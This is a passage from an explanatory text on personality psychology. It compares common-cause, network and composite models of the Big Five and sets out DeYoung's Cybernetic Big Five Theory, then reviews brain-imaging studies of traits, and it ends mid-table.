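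The environmental factors look surprisingly like the Big Five. There is no obvious reason why separate friends, jobs and illnesses should make a person both more talkative and more cheerful. McCrae and his colleagues called this the "puzzle of parallel structure". The resemblance is a particular problem for Five-Factor Theory, in which experience affects habits and attitudes but not the traits that tie them together. Defenders of the theory could reply that the differences between identical twins come partly from biological accidents, or that raters' assumption that talkative people are cheerful is enough to produce the pattern.

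Turkheimer takes the parallel structure as support for the phenotypic null hypothesis. It is evidence against the idea that the Big Five are five separate sets of genes, but it is compatible with a single inner cause. If genes and experiences can both make Anna more extraverted, and her extraversion then makes her more talkative and cheerful, both will produce the same pattern in her behaviour.

### Three models that fit the same data

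Answers to questions about the same Big Five trait typically correlate at only about 0.10 to 0.20. If responses to two statements on an extraversion questionnaire, "I like to go to parties" and "I like people", correlated at 0.20 and each had a heritability of 0.50, at least three different causal models would produce these figures.

In a common-cause model, a trait T produces the answers to every item:

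x = λT + e

This is the equation of factor analysis, where λ is the loading and e is the remainder, except that T is now something in the person that causes the answer, x. If both items have a loading of 0.45, their correlation is 0.45 × 0.45, or 0.20. If half the variance in T and half the variance in each remainder are genetic, each item has a heritability of 0.50.

In a network model there is no T. Cramer, van der Sluis and colleagues, in *Dimensions of Normal Personality as Networks in Search of Equilibrium*, proposed in 2012 that a dimension such as extraversion is a system of feelings, thoughts and habits that affect each other directly. Their subtitle is "You Can't Like Parties if You Don't Like People". Someone who likes people enjoys parties more, and someone who enjoys parties meets more people to like:

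parties = 0.1 × people + u₁

people = 0.1 × parties + u₂

The terms u₁ and u₂ stand for separate influences on each item. They are unrelated to each other, equally variable and half genetic. Solving the two equations gives:

parties = (u₁ + 0.1u₂) ÷ 0.99

people = (u₂ + 0.1u₁) ÷ 0.99

Each answer now contains a little of the other's separate influence. The correlation is 0.2 ÷ 1.01, or 0.20 again, and each item still has a heritability of 0.50. A gene that affected only how much someone likes people would also be associated with liking parties, as if it were a gene for extraversion.

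In a composite model the trait is just the total of its parts:

trait = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ...

The weights (w) are how much each part counts. The equation doesn't explain why the parts are correlated, so that needs a separate explanation. Suppose we add a third item, about talking a lot, and each item is affected by five equally strong, unrelated influences. Each item shares one influence with each of the other two items and has three to itself. Every pair then correlates at one-fifth, or 0.20, though no influence affects all three items. If half of the variance in each influence is genetic, the heritability of every item is 0.50, and so is the heritability of their total.

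A twin study of "parties" and "people" would produce the same correlations in all three cases, so the disagreement is not about whether traits are heritable. Lewis and Bates make the same point, that researchers who regard the broad traits as convenient summaries can accept that personality is heritable while denying that the genetic effects form a single system.

### Common and independent pathways

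With more than two items or facets, researchers can test a stricter consequence of the common-cause model. Suppose genes and experiences both affect the trait, and the trait affects the facets:

T = g × genes + u × experiences

facet = λT + remainder

Substituting one equation into the other, we find that, through T, genes affect the facet with strength λg and experiences affect it with strength λu. The ratio of these effects is g to u, whatever the loading λ. Facets may therefore differ in how strongly they reflect the trait, but in the part they share, the influence of genes relative to experiences must be the same for every facet.

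Geneticists call this the common-pathway model. The alternative is an independent-pathway model, in which genes and experiences act on the facets directly and the proportions can vary. If the common-pathway model fits the data significantly worse, a single trait can't account for everything the facets share.

This kind of analysis has cast doubt on a trait before. Hans Eysenck's theory of personality included a heritable trait called psychoticism. But when Heath and Martin analysed answers from 2,903 pairs of twins in 1990, they found two separate genetic factors instead of one. Other researchers had already concluded that psychoticism was a mixture of low agreeableness and low conscientiousness.

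Briley and Tucker-Drob tested all the Big Five on 807 pairs from Loehlin and Nichols's sample of American high-school twins. They scored 16 facets, three or four for each trait. Their estimates for neuroticism show how the model can fail. For the part of anxiety shared with the other facets, genes had a strength of 0.65 and each twin's own experiences 0.40. For rumination (dwelling on useless or troubling thoughts), the figures were 0.27 and 0.50. Genes therefore mattered more than experiences for anxiety but less for rumination, which shouldn't happen if the two facets vary together only because of a single trait.

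For extraversion the ratios were much closer, at about 1.1 for gregariousness, 1.4 for social confidence and 1.5 for assertiveness. The common-pathway model fitted about as well as the alternative model for extraversion and openness. It fitted significantly worse for neuroticism and agreeableness, and only just significantly worse for conscientiousness.

Earlier studies gave somewhat different results. Johnson and Krueger found in 2004 that the common-pathway model held for extraversion and neuroticism but not for the other three traits. Jang and colleagues found in 2002 that each of the five traits needed two genetic factors. Extraversion therefore has the best claim to be a single cause, though the evidence is mixed even for extraversion.

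These tests don't settle whether a trait is a single cause. By the usual standard, the common-pathway model still fitted all five traits fairly well in Briley and Tucker-Drob's sample. A poor fit rules out a trait that explains everything its facets share, but a real trait might still exist alongside smaller influences on two or three facets. A good fit doesn't establish a common cause either. The network described above would pass the test, because genes and experiences contribute equally to what its two items share.

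The facets also have a good deal of genetic variance of their own. For social confidence, 96 per cent of the genetic influence was shared with the other facets of extraversion. The figure was 40 per cent for gregariousness and 9 per cent for humility, a facet of agreeableness. Most of the genes that affect how much people enjoy company may therefore do so without making them more assertive or confident. Briley and Tucker-Drob thought that GWAS might have failed until then because researchers studied overly broad traits. Larger samples have since produced many associations with the broad traits, so breadth was not the main obstacle. But an association with total extraversion could come from a variant that affects only one facet.

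### Do all the parts predict the same things?

In *Towards more rigorous personality trait-outcome research*, Mõttus (2016) proposed a test that doesn't require twins. If a trait causes an outcome, each item that reflects the trait should correlate with the outcome in proportion to its loading. Suppose conscientiousness correlates with income at 0.25, and the item "I am self-disciplined" has a loading of 0.50. The item should then correlate with income at no more than 0.25 × 0.50, or 0.125. If the actual correlation is 0.30, something specific to self-discipline is probably responsible, and it may have produced much of the whole trait's correlation with income.

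Some well-known findings fail this test. Impulsiveness, which the NEO-PI-R treats as a facet of neuroticism, is associated with a high body mass index, but Antonio Terracciano and colleagues found that the association came entirely from two items about overeating. In another study, of Britons aged 60 to 90, less extraverted people were frailer, but this was due to two items about being active and lively, so the result is not evidence about whether sociability protects people from frailty. Facets of the same trait can also have opposite associations with an outcome, as some facets of conscientiousness do with body mass index.

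Mõttus thinks many associations, perhaps most, would pass, but researchers have rarely checked. Two facets passed in a study of body mass index, where every item of the assertiveness and order facets showed the association. But assertiveness belongs to extraversion and order to conscientiousness, so the result supported the two facets and neither broad trait.

Mõttus applies the same test to the causes of traits. If age changed assertiveness as a whole, all its items should change together. In *Descriptive, predictive and explanatory personality research* (2020), Mõttus, Wood and colleagues report that older people are more likely than younger ones to take charge of situations but less likely to make others do things. In one study, half of all facets had some items that rose with age and others that fell. Researchers could test genetic variants the same way. A variant that acts through extraversion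 should be associated with all the extraversion items, in proportion to their loadings.

They also report that the part of a single item's score that it doesn't share with its facet or broad trait can be heritable. This part is also stable over years and agrees to some extent with other people's ratings. This further weakens the argument from heritability. If heritability showed that something was a distinct inner cause, we would have to accept hundreds of such causes, one for almost every question on the form, and we would have no special reason to accept only the five broad traits.

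Critics object that Mõttus asks too much. Ozer, in *Prediction and Personality-related Outcomes*, calls the requirement "unnecessarily stringent" and doubts that psychologists know the structure of personality well enough to apply it. Another commentary in the same journal discussion points out that a trait may have opposing effects. For example, conscientiousness might make people plan their meals, which keeps their weight down, and also work long hours at a desk, which raises it. Items about planning and items about hard work would then correlate with weight in opposite directions, even though a single trait caused both behaviours.

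This is a good reason not to treat a failed test as proof that the trait has no effect. But someone who appeals to opposing effects should be able to identify and measure them. Otherwise almost any pattern of results would be compatible with a common cause.

### Whether a total can be a cause

Mõttus doubts that a trait can cause anything if it is only the total of its parts. He compares such a trait to socioeconomic status, which researchers often calculate from education, income, occupation and housing. People of low status are more likely to develop diabetes, but the cause may be their low income or lack of education, in which case "status" is just a convenient name for several causes.

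van Bork, Rhemtulla and Borsboom (2016), in *Composites Can Be Causal Too*, disagree. The number of people on a train is the number of men plus the number of women, and it determines how long a passenger takes to find an empty seat. Once we know the total, it doesn't help to know how many of the passengers are women. So the total is the cause of the delay, although it is nothing over and above the two numbers.

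Personality traits could work in the same way if their parts can substitute for each other. Suppose one person can't resist cravings and another eats too much of his favourite foods. If both gain the same amount of weight, the total of these tendencies may be what matters. Van Bork and colleagues suggest testing this by checking whether individual items still predict the outcome once the total is in the model. The result can depend on which outcome we want to predict. For example, to predict the number of high heels on the train, we need to know how many passengers are women.

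This seems right, and it means that a trait could be a cause without being a common cause. If every extraverted habit led to roughly the same number of new friends, total extraversion would be a cause of having friends. But a total can't explain its own parts. The number of people on a train doesn't explain why there are women on it. Likewise, if extraversion is only a total, it can't explain why Anna likes both parties and people, which is what McCrae and Costa need it to explain.

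The preprint *The Big Five Personality Traits Are Composites Rather Than Common Causes* argues that the Big Five don't correspond to five biological or mental entities, and that the items overlap in meaning and affect each other. It recommends using the total scores for description and prediction but says they are hardly any use for investigating causes. The argument of van Bork and colleagues suggests that this is too sweeping, since whether a total score matters has to be settled separately for each outcome.

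### Inferring causes that nobody has observed

Lee (2011), in *The Causes of Individual Differences*, defends the attempt to find hidden causes behind correlations. When Ronald Fisher wrote about genes in 1930, nobody knew what they were made of. Biologists had inferred their existence from patterns in how offspring resemble their parents, and the discovery of DNA's structure later showed what they physically were. A common factor might likewise begin as an inference from correlations and turn out to be real.

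Lee also argues that researchers can identify causes without random assignment. We know that the moon causes the tides and that smoking causes lung cancer, though neither the moon nor smoking has been randomly assigned. His 2012 article *Correlation and causation in the study of personality* applies the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causal graphs to personality. In these diagrams, an arrow from one variable to another means that altering the first would change the second. Lee hopes that researchers will trace causes forward from genes and backward from behaviour until the two paths meet in the brain.

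Lee's own work on intelligence is an example. People with higher IQs react slightly faster in simple tasks, and Lee traced this to the stage where the brain chooses a response, rather than to perceiving the signal or moving the hand. The finding gives researchers a specific process to investigate, though he acknowledges it doesn't yet show that this process makes people more intelligent.

The comparison with genes shows that it can be reasonable to hypothesize a hidden cause, but not that any particular factor is one. Early geneticists could test their inferences against precise patterns of inheritance. The nearest equivalents in personality research are the pathway models and Mõttus's test, and the Big Five have so far had mixed results on both.

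*What kind of causal modelling approach does personality research need?*, a reply to Lee, argues that causes in psychology often form feedback loops and may differ from person to person, so a single survey of many people can't reveal much about them. It recommends measuring the same people repeatedly at short intervals.

Such measurements could help to distinguish a network from a common cause. Suppose a coach teaches some shy people to enjoy parties. If extraversion is a network, they should gradually come to like people more as well. If it is a common cause, and the coaching affects only their enjoyment of parties, nothing else should change. But the coaching might change extraversion itself, and then everything would improve under either model. Researchers would then have to look at the order of the changes, because in a network people should enjoy parties more before they like people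 more, whereas a change in a common cause should affect both at about the same time.

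## Cybernetic Big Five Theory: traits as settings of goal-seeking mechanisms

McCrae and Costa attribute traits to biology but don't say what the biology does. *Cybernetic Big Five Theory* (2014), by the psychologist Colin DeYoung, tries to fill that gap. DeYoung starts from cybernetics, the study of systems that pursue goals and use feedback to correct their course. In his theory (CB5T), everyone has the same basic mechanisms for pursuing goals, and personalities differ because the settings of those mechanisms differ.

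### From a thermostat to a person

A thermostat is a simple feedback system. Someone sets it to 20 degrees, a sensor measures the room's temperature, and the device turns on the heating if the reading is below the target. The heating warms the room, which changes the next reading. The thermostat can therefore correct for an open window or a cold night without any information about either.

DeYoung divides human goal-seeking into a cycle of five stages. In his example, hunger makes finding food a man's current goal (goal activation). He decides to look in the refrigerator (action selection) and opens it (action). He sees nothing he is willing to eat (outcome interpretation), which doesn't match what he wanted (goal comparison). Because of the mismatch, the goal stays in place and the cycle starts again, perhaps with a trip to a restaurant. If he had found a good dinner, another goal would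 have taken over.

In practice the stages overlap, since people watch for results, and often plan the next step, while they are still acting. The cycle is a convenient simplification because people can rarely carry out more than one action at a time.

A parameter is a quantity that governs how strongly or how readily a mechanism responds. Suppose a thermostat controls its heater by this rule:

heating = gain × (target − temperature)

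Two thermostats are set to 20 degrees, and both rooms are at 17 degrees. The first has a gain of 1 kilowatt per degree, so it supplies 3 kilowatts, while the second has a gain of 0.5 and supplies 1.5. They supply different amounts of heat for the same target and reading, and still would if someone changed both targets to 22.

DeYoung makes a similar division in people. Their particular goals, knowledge of the world and strategies for getting what they want are stored in memory and mostly learned. The mechanisms that activate goals, select actions and detect mismatches work the same way whatever the goal is, and he attributes traits to lasting differences in the parameters of these mechanisms. A parameter shifts someone's average behavior but doesn't fix what they do at a given moment, because the mechanism also responds to the situation and to other mechanisms.

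### A function for each trait

According to CB5T, the Big Five are the main dimensions of personality because they correspond to the main functions of a person's goal-seeking system. DeYoung also divides each trait into two narrower "aspects", which he and his colleagues identified by factor analysis.

| Trait | Proposed function | Stages most involved | Aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Responding to rewards and pursuing them | Goal activation | Assertiveness, enthusiasm |
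| Neuroticism | Defending against uncertainty, threat and punishment | Goal comparison | Volatility, withdrawal |
| Openness | Exploring and making sense of information | Outcome interpretation | Openness, intellect |
| Conscientiousness | Protecting distant or abstract goals from disruption | Goal activation, action selection, action | Industriousness, orderliness |
| Agreeableness | Coordinating one's own goals with other people's | All | Compassion, politeness |

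Traits match the stages of the cycle only loosely, because most of the mechanisms work in parallel and affect several stages. An earlier theorist, Van Egeren, had assigned each trait to one stage.

In CB5T, Neuroticism depends on how readily a person responds defensively to a mismatch between what they want and what they have. Such a mismatch may only call for another attempt, but it can also be a sign of danger. DeYoung describes the danger in terms of psychological entropy, which is uncertainty about what is happening and what to do. Entropy rises with the number of plausible answers a person has to those two questions. Volatility is a tendency to respond with anger or panic. Withdrawal is a tendency to slow down or stop when motives conflict, as when a man wants to ask someone out but fears rejection. He is anxious while he still thinks he might succeed, and depressed if he decides that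 he can't.

Openness covers the exploration of both ideas and sensory experience, and DeYoung counts intelligence as part of it. He describes a study that supports dividing the trait into two aspects, intellect and a narrower form of openness. Intellect predicted working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information in mind, but not the unconscious learning of patterns, while the reverse was true of the narrower openness.

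Conscientiousness helps people follow rules and pursue goals weeks or years away despite more immediate temptations. Chimpanzees are the only other species in which researchers have found a similar dimension, so its mechanisms may have evolved recently. DeYoung admits that they may be less well understood than those of the other four traits.

Agreeableness fits the scheme less well. People can complete the cycle without considering anyone else, so DeYoung attributes the trait to additional mechanisms that evolved because humans depend on cooperation. This is plausible, but it means that goal-seeking alone accounts for at most four of the five traits, and that Agreeableness needs a separate premise about social life.

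### Extraversion and reward

In CB5T, a reward is anything that signals progress towards a goal or its attainment. Food and company are rewards for nearly everyone, and a solved equation is a reward for someone who set out to solve it. Extraversion reflects how strongly a person responds to rewards. On this account, extraverts are sociable because so many human rewards are social, and they are energetic, ambitious and cheerful because the same system responds to other kinds of reward. The theory therefore offers a reason why these characteristics go together, which factor analysis alone can't provide.

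On this account, introverts are less moved by the rewards around them. Being absorbed in an inner world, as introverts are usually pictured, would also take high openness. DeYoung therefore thinks "detachment" may be a more accurate word than "introversion".

Responding to a reward involves both wanting it and liking it. CB5T links wanting to assertiveness and dopamine, and liking mainly to enthusiasm and the brain's own opiates. Drug experiments support the distinction. When researchers gave people amphetamine, which increases dopamine activity, together with an opiate blocker, the usual pleasure disappeared. Wanting and liking still overlap in everyday life because most goals contain smaller ones. A tennis player who wins a semi-final enjoys the win and wants the title more because it is now closer.

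Researchers linked dopamine to extraversion before CB5T. Jeffrey Gray suggested that differences in how people's dopamine systems process reward would show up as a major dimension of personality, and Richard Depue and Paul Collins later identified that dimension as extraversion. *Dopaminergic foundations of personality and individual differences* describes this as the dominant neurobiological view of the trait.

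DeYoung (2013), in *The neuromodulator of exploration*, set out how the link might work. He builds on a model in which some dopamine neurons in the midbrain, called value-coding neurons, signal how far an event exceeds or falls short of expectations:

signal = reward received − reward expected

Suppose Anna expects a party to be worth 3 out of 10 and it turns out to be worth 7, so the signal is +4. Her value-coding neurons fire in a burst, she learns to expect more from such parties, and she becomes keener to go to them. If the next party is as good as she expects, there is no burst, and if it is worse, the neurons fire less than usual. If extraverts have a more responsive version of this system, they will learn more from the same pleasant surprise and try harder afterward.

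DeYoung doesn't identify what makes the dopamine system more responsive in some people than in others. People might differ in their dopamine receptors, in how quickly their cells reabsorb dopamine, or in how their dopamine neurons fire, but he found too little evidence to say how such differences affect particular traits. For now, the "setting" behind extraversion refers to whichever of these differences make people more sensitive to reward.

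The hypothesis still predicts that extraverts should learn better than introverts when experimenters reward correct answers, even if the task isn't social, and that drugs that act on dopamine should affect the two groups differently. DeYoung cites studies that found both effects, though he considers the brain-imaging evidence inconclusive because the samples were small.

Another prediction distinguishes the two aspects of extraversion, enthusiasm and assertiveness. People often coast for a while after reaching a subgoal. If enthusiasm reflects enjoyment and assertiveness reflects drive, then after finishing the first chapter of a thesis, a more enthusiastic student should be less eager to start the second, and a more assertive student should be more eager. Researchers would have to analyse both aspects together, because they are correlated and each could hide the other's effect. This is a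 good test because people wouldn't expect the result just from knowing what extraverts are like.

### Stability and plasticity

The Big Five are correlated with one another. Conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism tend to go together, and DeYoung calls what they share "stability", the capacity to keep pursuing a goal despite impulses and distractions. He calls what extraversion and openness share "plasticity", the tendency to create new goals, interpretations and strategies. The names come from a problem Stephen Grossberg described in learning systems, which have to adapt to change and yet keep working.

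Stability and plasticity aren't opposites. They are positively correlated when a single person does the rating, but the correlation nearly vanishes in studies that combine several raters, so it is probably due to bias. In a study of 400 specific behaviours, almost all those associated with stability, such as losing one's temper or using drugs, were less common in people high in that trait, while almost all those associated with plasticity, such as telling jokes and attending public lectures, were more common in people high in plasticity. This fits the idea that stability depends on restraint and plasticity on exploration, although some of these behaviours are close to what personality questionnaires ask about.

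CB5T links plasticity to dopamine and stability to serotonin. An unexpected event may be a threat or an opportunity, so DeYoung expects it to trigger two competing responses, exploration and caution. He proposes that dopamine promotes exploration and that noradrenaline, another brain chemical, promotes caution. Besides the value-coding neurons, the dopamine system contains "salience-coding" neurons, which respond to unexpected events whether they are good or bad, and which he ties to openness. When an investor's shares suddenly collapse, for example, her value-coding neurons become less active, which discourages her from buying more, while her salience-coding neurons become more active and she starts reading about what went wrong.

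The second half of this account requires information itself to be rewarding, and two studies with trivia questions suggest that it is. The more curious people were about an answer, the stronger the reward signal in their brains when they saw it. People were also willing to spend limited resources to find out the answers.

DeYoung also argues on evolutionary grounds that the dopamine system as a whole is likely to have one general function. Anything that changes how much dopamine the body makes will tend to affect every branch of the system at once, so branches that worked against each other would have been a disadvantage.

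The case for serotonin is much weaker. The 2014 paper presents the link to stability as a hypothesis and notes that serotonin regulates sleep, appetite and attention, so a difference in serotonin could affect many kinds of behaviour at once. CB5T does not treat either chemical as the sole cause of a trait. *The relationship between personality traits and Alzheimer’s disease* describes them as components of a broader regulatory system, which is a fair reading of the theory. Even so, the largest genome-wide study of the Big Five found only a weak signal for dopamine and serotonin neurons.

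### Two people and one setback

Two imaginary women, Ruth and Ella, differ in only one setting, which is how large a mismatch must be to set off a defensive response. On an invented scale, Ruth's threshold is 3 and Ella's is 6. Each has found a flat she likes, then hears from the landlord that someone else has taken it. The mismatch between what each woman wanted and what she has is 4.

Ella keeps her goal and rings about the next flat on her list. Ruth becomes anxious, rereads her messages to the landlord for mistakes and puts off the next call. If this happens often enough, Ruth may give up and stay where she is. Missing a bus (a mismatch of 2) would upset neither of them, and losing a job (a mismatch of 7) would upset both.

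Suppose Ruth and Ella each have 50 setbacks in a year, of which 30 are of size 2, 15 of size 4 and 5 of size 7. Ruth responds defensively to 20 and Ella to 5. Their friends would call Ruth the more neurotic, and she would probably score higher on a neuroticism questionnaire.

Joan has a threshold of 6, like Ella, but registers every mismatch as twice its size. The three kinds of setback count as 4, 8 and 14 for her, so she also responds defensively to 20 of the 50. Ruth and Joan show the same pattern, but a different parameter produces it in each of them.

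CB5T allows for this, because DeYoung expects many parameters to contribute to each trait. In his model of extraversion, they all affect sensitivity to reward, which in turn makes the facets vary together. This is a compromise in the dispute over whether a trait is a single cause. He also accepts that facets can affect each other directly, as in a network. Anxiety can disturb sleep, for example, and the resulting fatigue can contribute to depression. But he doubts that such chains alone would produce the same five groupings across cultures.

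A low threshold like Ruth's is not a disorder in itself. In *A Cybernetic Theory of Psychopathology*, DeYoung and Krueger (2018) define psychopathology as a persistent failure to move towards one's goals because one can't come up with effective new goals, interpretations or strategies when the old ones fail. They hold that an extreme trait is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. If Ruth rings another landlord the next day, she is functioning well enough.

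### The pattern and the mechanism beneath it

On DeYoung's definition, Ruth's neuroticism is the pattern of anxious responses that her low threshold produces, rather than the threshold itself. He defines traits as "probabilistic descriptions of relatively stable patterns" of emotion, motivation, cognition and behaviour in response to kinds of stimuli present in human cultures over evolutionary time, such as rewards, punishments and other people. The parameters cause these patterns, and he puts them in a separate box in his diagram of the theory.

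The definition combines two ideas that can conflict. DeYoung agrees with the psychologist William Fleeson that a trait is a distribution of states, so a sociable person is one who is in sociable states more of the time. But he also insists that traits appear only when the right stimuli are present. The first idea implies that Anna would become less sociable during her winter alone in the weather station, while the second implies that she would not, and that her trait is a disposition in Alston's sense, grounded in the parameters.

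DeYoung recognises a second, explanatory meaning of "trait", which is the typical level at which the underlying psychological processes operate. He accepts this use as a convenient shorthand but recommends caution, because psychologists know much more about the patterns than about their causes. The case of Ruth and Joan shows why he warns against treating a questionnaire score as a measure of any particular process.

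In Five-Factor Theory, by contrast, the trait is the inner cause, and behaviour is only evidence of it. If dopamine turned out to have nothing to do with extraversion, CB5T would lose an explanation, but extraversion as DeYoung defines it would remain. That result wouldn't refute Five-Factor Theory either, since McCrae and Costa don't name a mechanism, but in their theory the trait couldn't exist without the inner tendency.

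### What experience can change

In CB5T, genes and experience both help set the parameters, and experience can keep changing them throughout life. DeYoung says Five-Factor Theory confuses a genetic predisposition with the pattern that develops from it. This isn't quite fair, because McCrae and Costa also count illness and hormone exposure among the biological bases of traits. DeYoung's stronger objection is that if psychotherapy can change traits, other experiences can too.

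CB5T can also explain why people everywhere differ along the same dimensions. Everyone has the same mechanisms, and only the settings differ. This explanation still allows experience to affect traits.

The two theories also draw the line between traits and characteristic adaptations differently. McCrae and Costa give open-ended lists of adaptations, while DeYoung limits them to goals, interpretations and strategies that refer to a person's particular circumstances. Being argumentative is a trait, because people in every culture have had things to argue about, but being a trial lawyer is an adaptation. CB5T also counts general self-esteem as a trait, because people in every culture judge their own worth, whereas Five-Factor Theory would place it among the adaptations with the rest of the self-concept.

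In CB5T, adaptations can alter traits. Regular holidays in Peru, for instance, could eventually make Tom, the man with little appetite for novelty, more open. In DeYoung's own example, someone low in conscientiousness decides to put a career ahead of a favourite pleasure. The pleasure then competes less with work, so self-control becomes more effective, and the person may gradually become more conscientious.

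This fits the findings on work and migration better than Five-Factor Theory does, but it makes CB5T harder to refute. If people's traits change after they start a job, McCrae and Costa have to reconcile that with Five-Factor Theory. CB5T is compatible with either change or stability, unless its supporters say beforehand which experiences should alter which parameters.

### How testable the theory is

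The best-known parts of CB5T are the hardest to test. In a bachelor's thesis at the University of Tartu, *Critical Analysis of The Cybernetic Big Five Theory*, Andres (2021) judged the theory by seven criteria from the philosophy of science, including coherence, generality and refutability. He concluded that it was a strong candidate for a grand theory of personality but had not yet made accurate predictions beyond what it already explained.

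Andres rates CB5T too generously in places. He credits it with the predictive success of the Big Five, such as the finding that conscientious people do better at work. Psychologists can make that prediction from trait scores alone, so it is not evidence for the mechanisms. He also counts it as a strength that any behaviour can be placed somewhere in the five-stage cycle. This makes the cycle useful for describing behaviour, but it also means that no behaviour could show the cycle to be wrong.

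Andres's main criticism is that CB5T traces traits to kinds of stimuli that humans have always faced but has no systematic list of them, so nobody could have worked out the Big Five from the theory. He contrasts this with the biologist Richard Alexander's work on animal societies. Alexander used the evolution of social insects to work out what a vertebrate with a similar society would be like, including its diet and living conditions, before he knew that the naked mole-rat matched the description. A comparable theory of personality would predict which traits to expect in a given way of life. It might have predicted that the usual five factors would not clearly appear among forager-farmers in the Bolivian Amazon.

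CB5T also explains some findings only after the fact. In one study, managers felt more neurotic when they were acting more conscientiously, although conscientious people are generally less neurotic. DeYoung suggests that working hard towards a goal makes threats to it more noticeable, while in the long run diligence prevents failures. This is reasonable, but he acknowledges that it is speculative, and he could have explained the opposite result just as easily.

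The narrower claims are riskier. The prediction about coasting could easily fail. Andres mentions another that could fail just as easily: the frontal brain's wiring should be in better condition in people with high intellect and in worse condition in people with high openness. Such a failure would count against one proposed link, but supporters could replace that link and keep the general theory.

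Researchers can also simulate the mechanisms on a computer. Read and colleagues modeled an information-processing system in which extraversion, neuroticism and self-restraint are parameters, and DeYoung hopes that others will add the remaining traits. If changing one setting made such a model bolder, more persistent and quicker to learn from rewards, this would show that a single setting could produce the whole pattern, but not that the human brain works that way.

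A more ambitious way to make CB5T precise is to combine it with active inference, a mathematical theory of how organisms maintain themselves. In this theory, an organism has an internal model that predicts what it will sense. It can reduce prediction errors by revising the model or by acting to make the prediction come true. For example, a hungry man who expects to be well fed can make the expectation correct by eating. Adam Safron and DeYoung explore the combination in *Integrating Cybernetic Big Five Theory with the free energy principle* (2021). Active inference supplies the formal models, and CB5T describes in detail how people differ. According to *Embodied Cognition and the Structure of Personality*, stability and plasticity are central to the combined theory.

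A formal model can give a "setting" a definite meaning. One simple rule for updating a belief is:

new belief = old belief + weight × (evidence − old belief)

The weight lies between 0 and 1, and is higher when a person considers the evidence reliable compared with what he already believes. Suppose two people expect a new colleague's friendliness to be 8 out of 10, then get a greeting they would rate at 4. With a weight of 0.25 the belief falls to 7, and with 0.75 it falls to 5. Researchers could estimate each person's weight from choices in one task, then check whether it predicts trait scores and behaviour in a different task. Until they run a test like this, the connection with active inference adds little support to CB5T, because almost any behaviour counts as reducing prediction error if one assumes a suitable internal model.

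## Testing the proposed brain mechanisms

CB5T links extraversion to the brain's response to reward and neuroticism to its response to threat. If this is right, extraverts and introverts should differ in the parts of the brain that handle reward, and altering those parts should make people more or less extraverted. Researchers have tested these predictions with brain scans, genetic studies and drug trials.

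### Eysenck's arousal theory and Gray's two systems

Psychologists proposed brain mechanisms for traits long before CB5T. In the 1960s Hans Eysenck suggested that introverts have a more active brainstem arousal system, which keeps the rest of the brain alert. On his account, a noisy party pushes an introvert past a comfortable level of arousal, while an extravert needs the noise to reach that level. Experimenters tested this by recording brain waves and sweating. Introverts often reacted more strongly to moderate stimulation, but they weren't reliably more aroused at rest, as the theory required. Brain waves, heart rate and sweating also turned out to be able to change independently, so arousal isn't a single quantity.

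Based on experiments on animals, Jeffrey Gray proposed that one brain system responds to signals of reward and another to signals of punishment, and that people differ in how sensitive each system is. He later proposed that a third system responds to most threats and that the punishment system handles conflicts between goals, which is close to DeYoung's account of withdrawal.

Gray's ideas therefore remain part of CB5T, but much of the human evidence for them comes from questionnaires. Chen and Canli (2022), in *Nothing to see here*, describe a study of 330 adults in which a scale for the reward system correlated with extraversion and a scale for the inhibition system correlated with neuroticism. These correlations show that the two sets of questions overlap, but not that either set measures a brain system.

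### The size of brain regions

DeYoung, Hirsh and colleagues (2010), in *Testing predictions from personality neuroscience*, used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to measure the volume of brain regions in 116 healthy adults. They used an early version of DeYoung's theory to predict which regions would vary in volume with each trait, and controlled for age, sex and whole-brain volume.

The results supported the predictions for four of the five traits, but not for openness. Extraversion varied with the volume of the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that processes information about rewards. Conscientiousness varied with the volume of the lateral prefrontal cortex, which people use for planning and self-control. Neuroticism varied with the volume of regions involved in threat and punishment, and agreeableness with the volume of regions that process other people's intentions.

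Making predictions from a theory is better than searching the whole brain and explaining whatever turns up. But many regions respond to threat, so a result in any of several regions could have counted as support for the prediction about neuroticism. The sample of 116 people was also small for this kind of study.

Later findings often conflicted with these and with each other. According to the literature review in *Widespread associations between trait conscientiousness and thickness of brain cortical regions*, more neurotic people had more grey matter in the left middle temporal gyrus in a sample of 116, but less in a sample of 507. Results conflicted even between large studies. One study of 1,050 people linked neuroticism to a larger amygdala, a structure involved in fear, but Gray, Owens and colleagues (2018), in *No evidence for morphometric associations of the amygdala and hippocampus*,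 later found no such link in 1,105 young adults.

In *Little evidence for associations between the Big Five personality traits*, Avinun, Israel and colleagues (2020) ran a broader test on 1,107 university students. The students completed the full 240-item NEO-PI-R. The researchers measured the thickness and surface area of the cortex (the brain's outer layer), the volume of deeper structures and, in 778 of the students, the condition of the brain's wiring.

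The researchers first tried to reproduce 15 associations from an earlier study of about the same size. None reached even the ordinary 5 per cent level of significance. When they stopped controlling for the students' ancestry, three did, but two of these were in the opposite direction from the original finding. A study with a sample of 1,107 would detect a true correlation of 0.10 more than 90 per cent of the time, so most of the original associations were probably either weaker than that or due to chance.

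Avinun and colleagues then tested 98 brain measures against each of the five traits, for a total of 490 tests. After they corrected for the number of tests, only one association remained significant. Students with a larger surface area in the superior temporal gyrus, a region involved in language, were slightly less conscientious. The association accounted for 0.44 per cent of the variance, and most earlier studies hadn't found it. The researchers also tested the narrower facets, analysed men and women separately, and used a finer map of the cortex. Out of 5,640 tests in all, the only association that remained significant was between the same region and dutifulness, a facet of conscientiousness.

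Chen and Canli reviewed all the literature published up to March 2020 and found 70 studies of grey matter volume, 20 of cortical thickness and 9 of surface area. Many studies reported significant results, but often in opposite directions. Some studies of extraversion, for example, linked it to more grey matter in the orbitofrontal cortex, and others linked it to less.

They then pooled the studies of volume that had searched the whole brain: 18 for extraversion, 17 for neuroticism and 11 or 12 for each of the other traits. No region was reliably associated with any trait. This result did not change when they excluded patients or unusual scanning methods, or when they adjusted for participants' age or sex.

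An earlier meta-analysis linked extraversion to several regions, including the medial orbitofrontal cortex, as DeYoung's theory predicts. Chen and Canli attribute the disagreement between the two analyses to differences in software and in the studies each team included. A robust association shouldn't depend on such choices. However, Chen and Canli's analysis used the locations of the strongest results in each paper rather than the original scans, and a dozen studies may be too few to detect a weak association.

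### Why small samples give unstable results

A sample correlation differs from the true one by chance, and the difference is larger in small samples. Suppose the true correlation between a trait and the size of a brain region is 0.05. The table gives the range that would contain 95 per cent of sample correlations, and the smallest correlation that would be significant at the 5 per cent level.

| People in the study | Range of sample correlations | Smallest significant correlation |
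|---|---|---|
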